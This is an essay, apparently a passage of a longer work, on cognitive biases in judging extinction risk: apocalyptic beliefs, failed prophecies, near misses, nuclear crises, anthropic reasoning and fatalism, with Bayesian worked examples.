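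According to *Secular apocalyptic themes in nuclear era*, a chapter of the book *The End of the World As We Know It*, secular stories of the end of the world typically describe a disaster with no redemption after it, and those about nuclear weapons are among the most fatalistic. The chapter also describes a recorded telephone message that promised callers "a strictly do-it-yourself apocalypse". More than ten thousand people rang between September and December. But the message also offered to put callers in touch with groups resisting particular threats, which would make little sense if its makers thought the end was certain.

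Hughes argued mainly from historical resemblance, which is weak evidence that anyone is reasoning badly. Nearly every political campaign, including campaigns for clean drinking water, has opponents, a sense of urgency and the goal of a better world. The resemblance is still a reason to check whether people have evidence for each part of what they believe.

### Fiction recalled as precedent

Most people remember novels and films about human extinction, and they can easily treat these as past cases because there are no real ones to remember. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and the last people alive wait in Australia for the fallout to drift south. A reader who later thinks about nuclear war may assume that it would kill everyone and that survivors could do nothing useful. But Shute chose how much fallout there was, and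 he had it reach Melbourne because the plot required it.

Bayes's rule explains why remembering a story about a danger should count for little in judging how likely that danger is. Novelists write about dangers that make good plots, whether or not those dangers are likely. The novel is about equally probable in either case, so its existence leaves the odds where they were. Likewise, ten films about asteroid impacts shouldn't make us think an impact is more likely. Readers can learn from a novelist's careful research, but what they learn depends on the research, not on how vividly they remember the ending.

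Some dangers also suit plots better than others. A film usually needs a villain or a deadline, and a few characters whose choices decide everything. Harvests that fail slowly in forty countries don't fit this well, so a person trying to recall ways the world could end will probably think of too many invasions and too few crop failures.

Fiction can still suggest a possibility worth checking. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* (1914), and the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel about a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wells's bombs kept exploding for weeks, unlike real ones. Szilard took the general possibility seriously and relied on physics for the details. Dismissing atomic bombs in 1933 because they came from a novel would have been the same mistake as believing in them for that reason.

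### A survey of beliefs about the end

Psychologists who studied apocalyptic beliefs used to ask mainly whether people thought the end was near. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, also asked what kind of end people expected. They first developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. It measures five dimensions of belief: how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal control the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

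The main study surveyed 1,409 American adults. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each participant then read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, 2026). Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions included spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government (StudyFinds, *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe*, 2026).

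| Belief about the end | Responses of people who held it more strongly |
|---|---|
| It is close | Saw the risk as more severe; supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risk as more severe; supported extreme action more |
| God or a supernatural force will cause it | Supported extreme action less |
| I have some control over it | Tolerated more risk; supported extreme action more |
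| It will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk; supported extreme action more |

Nearly a third of the sample expected the world to end within their lifetime, but this doesn't show that a third of Americans expect human extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some people use "the end of the world" to mean extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the physical destruction of the Earth. A transformation into something better isn't an existential risk. The researchers also chose their sample for religious variety, so it may not match the country as a whole. However, StudyFinds reports national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans said they were living in the end times.

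People in every religious group tended to agree that humans help determine humanity's fate, but they differed much more about God's role. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause and to think that the end would turn out well, while people with no religion expected neither and thought the end was further off. In most groups, young people held stronger beliefs about the end than old people.

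The researchers assigned the risks at random but could not assign the beliefs, so the data are correlational and don't show whether the beliefs changed anyone's attitude to the risks. Someone might read about pandemics, become frightened and conclude that the end is near. Or a third factor might produce both the belief and the attitude. The researchers checked several candidates, including neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, and the beliefs still predicted the responses. This makes those explanations less likely but doesn't rule out others.

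The correlations also don't show that anyone is making an error. A person who expects nuclear war to end the world soon should rate it as severe, just to be consistent. It would be more suspicious if expecting the end soon made people equally worried about everything, including supply chains, because few people have a reason to think that a shortage of computer chips will wipe out humanity.

The researchers were puzzled that people who see the end as good supported extreme action against the things that might bring it about. This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Billet suggested to DW that people who expect a utopia, and a personal role in reaching it, can bear threats that distress others. That might explain why they tolerate more risk, but not why they support extreme action. Part of the explanation might be that the actions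 on offer included overthrowing the government. Someone who looks forward to the end of the present order could favour that for reasons unrelated to preventing a pandemic.

Billet has also claimed that dread of a climate apocalypse weakens young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His own survey doesn't support this, since people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it at least said they wanted more done. The cross-national study *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026) describes other evidence on religion and climate as mixed. It cites research on young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse more as renewal than as destruction, so a survey question that describes the end only as ruin may not capture their views.

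Some experiments come closer to demonstrating an error because they measured how people responded to a prediction. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reports two studies in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted an article predicting the end of humanity less than people without that belief did. In three further studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's work or descendants, made believers in the soul resist scientific evidence for such an end more strongly. Expecting to survive the end or hoping to leave something behind does not change how good the evidence is.

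### Do people believe what they say?

Many people said the world might end in December 2012, when a cycle of the ancient Mayan calendar was due to finish. In *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy cites an international Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven said the end was near, and 8% named that December as the date. Few of them seem to have worried about it. They did not rush to visit their families or take out large loans they expected never to repay. Levy concludes that they weren't really believers, and that such predictions are "more to be enjoyed than feared".

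Levy is probably right about many of them, but a loan is a harder test than it looks. Suppose someone can borrow an amount L before the date and must repay R after it, if there is still anyone to repay. Let p be their probability that the world will end first. Leaving aside interest and other uses for the money, the loan is worth taking if:

L > (1 − p) × R

Someone who is 90% sure the world will end in December should be happy to borrow $100 now and promise to repay $900 in January. Someone who is 10% sure should promise no more than about $111. Even a 10% chance would be an astonishing thing to believe, but it would hardly affect anyone's borrowing. Visiting one's parents is a better test of belief, because it takes little effort and would make sense even at 10%.

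Some people do act on such beliefs. Before the year 2000, when many feared that computers would fail as the date changed, some American evangelicals stored food and water, hoarded gold and cash and bought handguns. Their conduct makes it hard to say that they were only enjoying a story. The participants in Billet's survey are harder to judge, since they only had to tick a box in favour of spending a tenth of the national income.

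Levy suspected that some members of the public enjoy predictions of climate breakdown as others enjoyed the Mayan prophecy. He did not think this of climate scientists, who are anxious about the future and sometimes decide not to have children. They also gather evidence under scrutiny from well-funded sceptics. A scientist who decides against having children shows that she believes her forecast. But people have given up a great deal for baseless predictions, so only her measurements can show that the forecast is sound.

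### The flood that did not come

Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, lost his job in December 1954 for promoting the teachings of Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. Martin believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover, with several paid observers, and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In their account, the believers had mostly avoided publicity until the saucers failed to arrive. Early on 21 December, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The believers then began telephoning newspapers and seeking converts. Festinger and his colleagues attributed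 this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People who had given up too much to admit a mistake could relieve the discomfort by persuading others, whose agreement would reassure them.

The book became a standard account of how people respond when a prophecy fails. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Thomas Kelly, 2025) compares it with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with magazines of the time, and argues that its central claims are false. The group had already been recruiting for months when the prophecy failed. In April 1954 Martin recorded messages from extraterrestrials that told her to spread the news. According to the book, apparently none of the editors who received Laughead's announcement in August printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September. The psychologists' own notes from 19 December describe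 Martin handing callers over to "lieutenants" for instruction. On Christmas Day, after the failure, an observer saw no sign of recruiting.

Kelly also found that the observers had shaped the events they were studying. The believers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the crucial night he criticised Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials for one of the members. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, so many of the people who seemed to share the believers' faith were pretending.

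Whether the believers gave up their belief depends on which belief is meant. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly counts this as abandoning the prophecy, and points out that 24 later books of Martin's teachings never defend it. But reinterpreting a failed prediction as a spiritual event is also a way to avoid admitting that it failed. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space for years. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs deepened, and that flaws in the study weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seems to think.

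The claim that failed prophecies make groups recruit harder is weaker. Kelly lists later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failure did not increase recruitment and often reduced it. He also argues that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because a group that falls apart in a fortnight leaves little to study. Believers seem to give up the date more readily than the larger story. Martin could give up the date of 21 December and still believe in the extraterrestrials, since nothing that day had shown that they didn't exist.

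A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then campaigned successfully to spread their theory, much as the theory says people do. The comparison doesn't quite work, because Kelly thinks the psychologists knew their account was false, and people who knowingly mislead others are not clinging to a belief.

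### Rejecting a warning because it resembles a prophecy

After so many failed prophecies, it is tempting to dismiss every new warning. Hughes noted that people sometimes wave away talk of catastrophic technology as millennial hysteria. The argument behind this reaction runs roughly as follows:

1. People have predicted the end of the world many times.
2. They have always been wrong.
3. This warning also predicts the end of the world.
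4. Therefore, this warning is probably wrong too.

Failed predictions of the end of the world are good evidence against a new one that uses the same method to make the same kind of claim. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, have predicted the apocalypse several times. If someone works out another date from scripture in the same way, it is reasonable to doubt it without studying the calculation closely. More broadly, people often announce the end of the world when nothing is wrong, so another announcement is, by itself, very little evidence of danger.

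The argument fails when the method is different. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid may hit the Earth expects a disaster from the sky, as Martin did. But the astronomer measures an orbit instead of relying on automatic writing, so the failures of automatic writing are no evidence against the astronomer's method. Others can also check that method on smaller cases. In October 2008, astronomers found an asteroid a few metres across and correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere over Sudan less than a day later.

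It also matters whether a warning gives a date or a probability. If a prophet says that the world will certainly end on 21 December, she is proved wrong if it still exists on the 22nd. Suppose a scientist puts the risk at 1% over the next century, and a sceptic who thinks there is no risk gives even odds on which of them is right. A safe century has a probability of 99% on the scientist's view and 100% on the sceptic's, so it moves the odds on the scientist only from 1:1 to 0.99:1. Someone who counts the safe century as another failed prophecy has treated a small probability as a certainty.

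The Doomsday Clock can cause this confusion. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created it in 1947 to express the danger of nuclear war, and it now covers other threats too. According to Nautilus' *What doomsday prophecies say about us*, it stands at 85 seconds to midnight. The hands don't represent a date or a stated probability, so the clock's history is not a series of failed predictions, even though midnight has been minutes away for nearly eighty years and has never come. For the same reason, the latest setting is not a measurement.

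In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He argued from population figures but was badly wrong, partly because farmers learned to grow much more food. His failure is a fair reason to distrust later forecasts that assume farmers won't adapt, but it has no bearing on whether a laboratory could make a dangerous virus. The warnings about computer failures in 2000 are harder to judge. Few serious failures occurred, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the warnings may have been wrong or the repairs may have prevented the failures. Some countries that made fewer repairs also had little trouble, which suggests that at least the more dramatic predictions were exaggerated.

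Hughes advised using knowledge of millennial patterns to separate a sound assessment from the cultural baggage around it. This means judging each claim in a warning separately. Suppose a virologist says that an engineered virus could kill most of humanity, that it will happen within five years, and that only her institute can prevent it. She may have laboratory results to support the first claim but nothing to support the deadline, and her claim about the institute deserves the suspicion people usually have of fundraising. Listeners who dismiss the whole warning because she sounds like a prophet will ignore the laboratory results, but if they accept all of it, they may give money to the wrong place.

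## Trusting to luck

People trust to luck when they accept that a danger is real but do nothing about it because it hasn't harmed them yet. They may have a fairly accurate idea of what could go wrong, unlike people who regard extinction as a mystery or fit it into a prophecy.

Some people who trust to luck expect their good fortune to continue. A driver may know that other people have died while reading text messages at the wheel, but feel that she will be all right because she has done it for years. Others mistake past luck for skill or control. The risk consultant Peter Sandman (2014) imagines swerving while texting, pulling back into his lane just in time and concluding that he must be a really good driver. Others knowingly accept a gamble. A patient whose disease would probably kill her within a year may therefore agree to an operation that kills one person in fifty. She hopes to be lucky,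 but her decision doesn't depend on a mistake.

These people can sound alike after things have gone well, but you can usually tell them apart by asking them for the odds. The first driver knows the general odds but makes an exception for herself, while the driver who swerved denies that luck was involved. The patient can state the odds and explain why she took them.

### When a gamble is reasonable

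Leaving a danger alone is reasonable when prevention would cost more than the expected loss it would remove. Suppose a homeowner's expected flood damage is $200 a year. If a wall that stops every flood costs $1,000 a year, she should do without it, and her decision would still be right if a flood came next spring. If the wall costs $50 a year and she still does without it, she is probably trusting to luck.

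People can also accept very large risks for something they value. Long after the first Moon landing, Neil Armstrong said he had thought there was a 90% chance of getting home safely and only a 50% chance of landing. He understood the danger, agreed to it and had spent years helping to reduce it.

Extinction differs from both cases. Most of the people who would die have not agreed to the gamble, and many have never heard of it. The homeowner can also spend the money she saved by not building a wall on repairs, but nobody would be left to repair anything after extinction.

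Even so, a precaution against extinction may not be worth its price. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of such precautions are much too high, partly because they ignore the risks that would remain. Suppose every century carries the same chance of extinction. If that chance is 1%, humanity will survive 99 more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises the average to 100. If the chance is 50%, the average rises from one to two. The gain is one century in both cases because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. A government could use this argument to turn down an expensive precaution without relying on luck, but it would have to defend the assumption that the risk will stay the same in later centuries.

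### How near misses become reassuring

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. A hurricane may weaken just before it reaches a city, or trees may stop a mudslide above a house. People can take such an event as a warning or as a sign that they are safe, and the experiments suggest that they often find it reassuring.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. They apparently judged the manager by the result and gave credit for luck.

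Further experiments tested whether knowing about near misses changed people's own choices. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen gave figures for a simulation in which players controlled a rover on Mars. Players learned that a severe sandstorm was very likely, and that driving through one carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of this half chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

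Players don't seem to have concluded from the earlier escapes that the 40% figure was too high, though that would have been reasonable. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability they gave. They suggested that people calculate a probability by following rules but get their feeling of danger from associations. If so, someone can give the correct probability of a disaster and still act as if it were much lower.

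*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examines near misses from natural hazards. Both professional risk experts and members of the public became less cautious about flood insurance and evacuation after a near miss, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

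Near misses don't always make people complacent. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared different ways of seeing them, using scenarios about a household deciding whether to flee a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this. But in Sandman's summary of the group's research, people who heard about an alarming near miss were only about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near miss at all.

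In these experiments, people made choices in invented situations where a mistake would hurt nobody. Evidence from real organisations is more mixed. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. According to the Georgetown McDonough School of Business summary of this research, the cause is complacency after success, which leads managers to settle into routines and search less for improvements.

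It can also be rational to find a near miss reassuring. Sandman gives the example of a workplace where a tank has almost exploded hundreds of times. A safety officer may know from records elsewhere that a certain share of such incidents end in an explosion, so she sees each new incident as another sign of danger. The workers don't know that share, so they can reasonably take hundreds of incidents without an explosion as evidence that the tank is sturdier than it looks.

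The workers' inference depends on conditions staying the same. Sandman points out that every nurse has broken an infection-control rule without anyone falling ill, and that nurses may conclude from this that the rules leave a margin for error. That may be true for ordinary germs, but acting on it could be fatal when a patient has Ebola. Someone who has lived through many mild epidemics could make the same mistake about an engineered virus.

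### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket, and hot gas escaped past them. Engineers had found burnt seals after several earlier flights, but those flights had all returned safely, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Ansell explains in *Disaster Incubation* that groups gradually develop a working culture that accepts or overlooks certain risks, and professional standards then make those risks seem legitimate. Vaughan also found that dividing information between departments made the problem worse.

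The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of this reasoning. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a seal. Some people at NASA concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three, as if it could survive three times as much damage. Feynman objected that the seals were never designed to burn at all, so the damage showed that something was happening that the engineers did not understand.

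He also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttles had made 24 successful flights. The chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. By Bayes's rule, the successes should have raised the odds in favour of the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

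Columbia was the second shuttle lost. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the shuttle came apart on its way home, killing seven more people. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem.

Investigators always look for warnings after an accident, and Sandman notes that they almost always find some. A fairer test is whether the part that failed had produced more warnings than the parts that worked. In Challenger's case, there is also evidence from before the accident. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against launching in such cold weather.

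Organisations can become better at noticing near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which Madsen and colleagues found that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

### Mistaking luck for control

The psychologist Ellen Langer coined the term "illusion of control" for an unjustified expectation of personal success in situations governed by chance. In her best-known experiment, published in 1975, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Langer thought choosing, which normally takes skill, had made people feel more likely to win.

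Later tests have challenged that explanation. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted, unless it actually improved their chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that one of the identical options was better. Someone who already thinks seven is a lucky number, for example, will value the freedom to pick it. People in Langer's experiment may also have asked high prices because they were attached to their tickets or feared regretting the sale.

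Another problem is that Langer's participants had no control at all, so any error they made had to be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) varied how much control people had. People with little control tended to overestimate it, but those with a lot tended to underestimate it. People may therefore judge their control poorly rather than always exaggerate it.

The illusion of control is harder to apply to catastrophes because people can have some control over them. A president in a nuclear crisis can affect the outcome by delaying an attack or offering a compromise, but he can't control every submarine captain or radar operator. Experiments with lottery tickets can't show whether his confidence is too high or too low, so researchers have to look at how past crises ended.

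### Nuclear crises that ended well

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on that submarine rather than one of the three others sent with it, helped calm him down. Witnesses disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

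On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the sensors. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that it was lucky he had been on duty that night.

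In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that people have failed to learn from such crises because they are too confident that nuclear weapons can be controlled, and that security scholars should take luck seriously as part of the explanation. Pelopidas also challenges the comforting assumption that the weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful, using previously unused sources on how the French experienced and later interpreted the Cuban crisis. If historians leave luck out, they will record a lucky escape as good crisis management, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants rated the lucky manager highly.

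One objection is that some near misses show safeguards working. The Soviet military had put a person between the satellites and the missiles so that someone could question a warning, and Petrov did. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had really come close to nuclear war, but Chatham House treats the Cuban missile crisis as a case of near nuclear use.

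One way to judge an incident is to ask whether what prevented disaster would probably work again. A rule requiring a second officer's consent should still apply on the next shift. If Petrov was right about his colleagues, an officer on another shift might not have shared his scepticism. His case therefore gives some evidence of both a sound safeguard and luck, and historians may reasonably disagree about the proportions.

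Engineers combine such evidence using probabilistic risk analysis, which breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the chance of each one. The engineer Martin Hellman notes that analysts have used it for nuclear reactors and space systems, and finds it surprising that the United States has not seriously considered it when forming nuclear strategy. He explains that it is harder to apply there because an international crisis can be more or less severe, whereas a cooling pump either works or fails.

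In its simplest form, the method gives:

yearly risk of war = crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to war

A longer list of near misses raises the estimate of how often crises happen. But each crisis that ended peacefully is a reason to lower the estimated chance that a crisis leads to war. Suppose someone initially thinks every value of that chance, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. After k crises without a war, probability theory gives an estimate of 1 ÷ (k + 2) for the chance that the next one leads to war.

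| Crises in 80 years | Crises per year | Estimated chance that a crisis leads to war | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 1 in 4 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1 in 12 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 in 42 | 1.2% |

Counting twenty times as many crises only doubles the estimated risk. If people already knew that 2% of such crises lead to war, the risk would rise twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1% a year. Sandman's safety officer knows the equivalent rate from her records, but nobody has such records for nuclear war, because no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in one. Arguments about how many incidents belong on the list therefore matter less than they seem to, and evidence about how each one ended matters more.

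### What eighty years of peace can show

Many people find it reassuring that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Those eighty years should reassure them somewhat, but the question is how much.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war has always been 0.1%, 1% or 2%, with each equally likely. The compounding formula gives the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war at each rate, and Bayes's rule then gives the person's updated beliefs.

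| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without war | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 59% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| 2% | 20% | 33% | 13% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war should lower the person's average estimate of the yearly risk from about 1.0% to 0.6%. Their estimate of the risk over the next hundred years should fall from about 53%, but only to about 35%. That record is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one.

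Someone who began with good reasons to think the risk was far below 0.1% would end up less worried, and someone who began with rates of 1% and above would end up more worried. The calculation also assumes that the risk has been constant and will remain so. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that many leaders of new nuclear powers head highly personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion constrain them less. Past peace between other governments is weak evidence of how those leaders would behave.

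People can also draw the opposite conclusion, that after eighty years a war is overdue. Sandman compares this with a roulette player who bets on 27 because it hasn't come up all night. If the yearly risk is constant, a safe year doesn't make war any more likely the next year. If tension between two countries builds up over time, the evidence of danger is the tension, not the number of years since 1945.

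### Disasters that nobody could look back on

Some researchers think it is a mistake to count survival as evidence of safety when the danger would have killed everyone, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of those that would leave no observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that no one could observe.

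Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2005 about the four billion years that life on Earth has lasted. If intelligent beings take that long to evolve, they will always find that their planet has been lucky, even if disasters sterilise a typical neighbourhood of the universe every thousand years.

Ćirković and colleagues used an example in which there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Most histories with many eruptions end in extinction, so people who are still alive will probably find few eruptions in their past. The frequency they should expect to find is the chance of an eruption that people survive, divided by the chance of getting through the period:

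(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The true chance is 1/2, which is 5.5 times higher. Survivors who trust their geological records might seem far too optimistic.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not that conclusion. The calculation starts from a known rate of eruptions and predicts what survivors will find, but real survivors have to infer the rate from what they find. Their survival is evidence too, because humanity is much more likely to last if eruptions are rare.

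A small example shows how the evidence fits together. Suppose people have survived eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1/2 or 1/11 per period:

- The chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher rate. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1.
- Among people who survive, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is about 10% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher rate. This favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1.

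The combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The survivors would get the same answer if they ignored how deadly eruptions are and treated them like heads in eleven coin tosses. Thomas thinks his opponents focus on the evidence for the higher rate and neglect the evidence from survival itself, although he admits that he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues unclear.

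Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. She would still be alive if an eruption had wiped out humanity. But she and a person on Earth can have the same records and know the same facts about eruptions, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate.

Anyone who believes in the anthropic shadow has to take the existence of observers as given and not count it as evidence. Thomas compares this with a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is weak evidence about the diet, because he would have found centenarians anyway. He would have much stronger evidence if he had picked ten young people at random and they had all reached 100. A defender of the shadow has to think that humanity resembles the centenarians, perhaps because the universe is so large that somebody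 was bound to survive somewhere.

Thomas has to assume that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. He thinks everyone reasons this way about coins, but acknowledges that philosophers dispute it. He also assumes that someone learns nothing about volcanoes from finding out "I am the person on Earth, not the Martian." These assumptions seem easier to accept than ignoring humanity's survival, since people normally use everything they know.

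If Thomas is right, humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is good evidence about natural dangers. Using a model by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, he finds that it supports an annual risk of natural extinction of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than an annual risk of 1 in 14,000. But early humans never faced engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, so their survival is not direct evidence of how dangerous either is.

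The dispute makes little difference for most nuclear wars, because they would leave people alive to record them, but it matters for a war that killed everyone. Suppose the three illustrative rates applied to such a war. After eighty years of peace, someone who refused to count survival as evidence would keep the original estimate of about 53% for the risk over the next century, while someone who followed Thomas would lower it to 35%.

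## Fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Fatalists skip precautions because they think precautions make no difference, unlike people who skip them because they expect to be lucky. Fatalists about human extinction usually expect the worst. They may say, for example, that nuclear weapons exist, so somebody will eventually use them all and no treaty can stop it. But someone who thinks humanity is bound to survive, however careless people are, is also a fatalist.

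According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the word commonly refers to resignation about something that seems inevitable, but philosophers usually mean the view that we are powerless to do anything except what we actually do. Edward Craig's *Fatalism* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes the view that human choices have no influence on the future. Craig finds this barely coherent, and suggests that people who say it may only be expressing resignation. It is hard to believe about everything, since even drinking from a glass of water affects how much is left. People who are fatalists about extinction usually apply the view only to extinction, and still act as if their choices matter in daily life, for example by looking both ways before they cross the road.

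Determinism is one of several attitudes that resemble fatalism. It is the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, but those causes include people's decisions. A thermostat obeys fixed physical laws, but the house will still get cold if someone removes it. Similarly, a determinist can believe both that a treaty would prevent a war and that earlier events have already settled whether governments will sign it.

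Fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, is different from a high estimate of danger. A surgeon may think a patient has a 90% chance of dying in an operation, and still operate because the patient will certainly die without it. Fatalism is also different from low efficacy, which is doubt that an effective action exists or that one can take it. A bus driver may think that presidents can prevent a nuclear war but that she can't. She is probably right about her own influence, and she still thinks the outcome depends on what somebody does. Calm acceptance is different too, because it is a feeling about the outcome rather than a belief about its causes. A woman with a serious illness may have accepted death and still take every pill on time.

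You can usually identify a fatalist by asking whether it would make any difference if everyone with power over the danger did their best, because only a fatalist has to answer that it wouldn't.

### The Idle Argument

The best-known argument for doing nothing is more than two thousand years old. Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, gives it in roughly this form:

1. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
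2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called fatalist reasoning the Idle Argument because anyone who followed it would do nothing. It began as an objection to the Stoics, who thought that fate governed everything. Their critics replied that in that case nobody had a reason to act. Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, therefore had to explain how someone who believed in fate could still have a reason to call a doctor.

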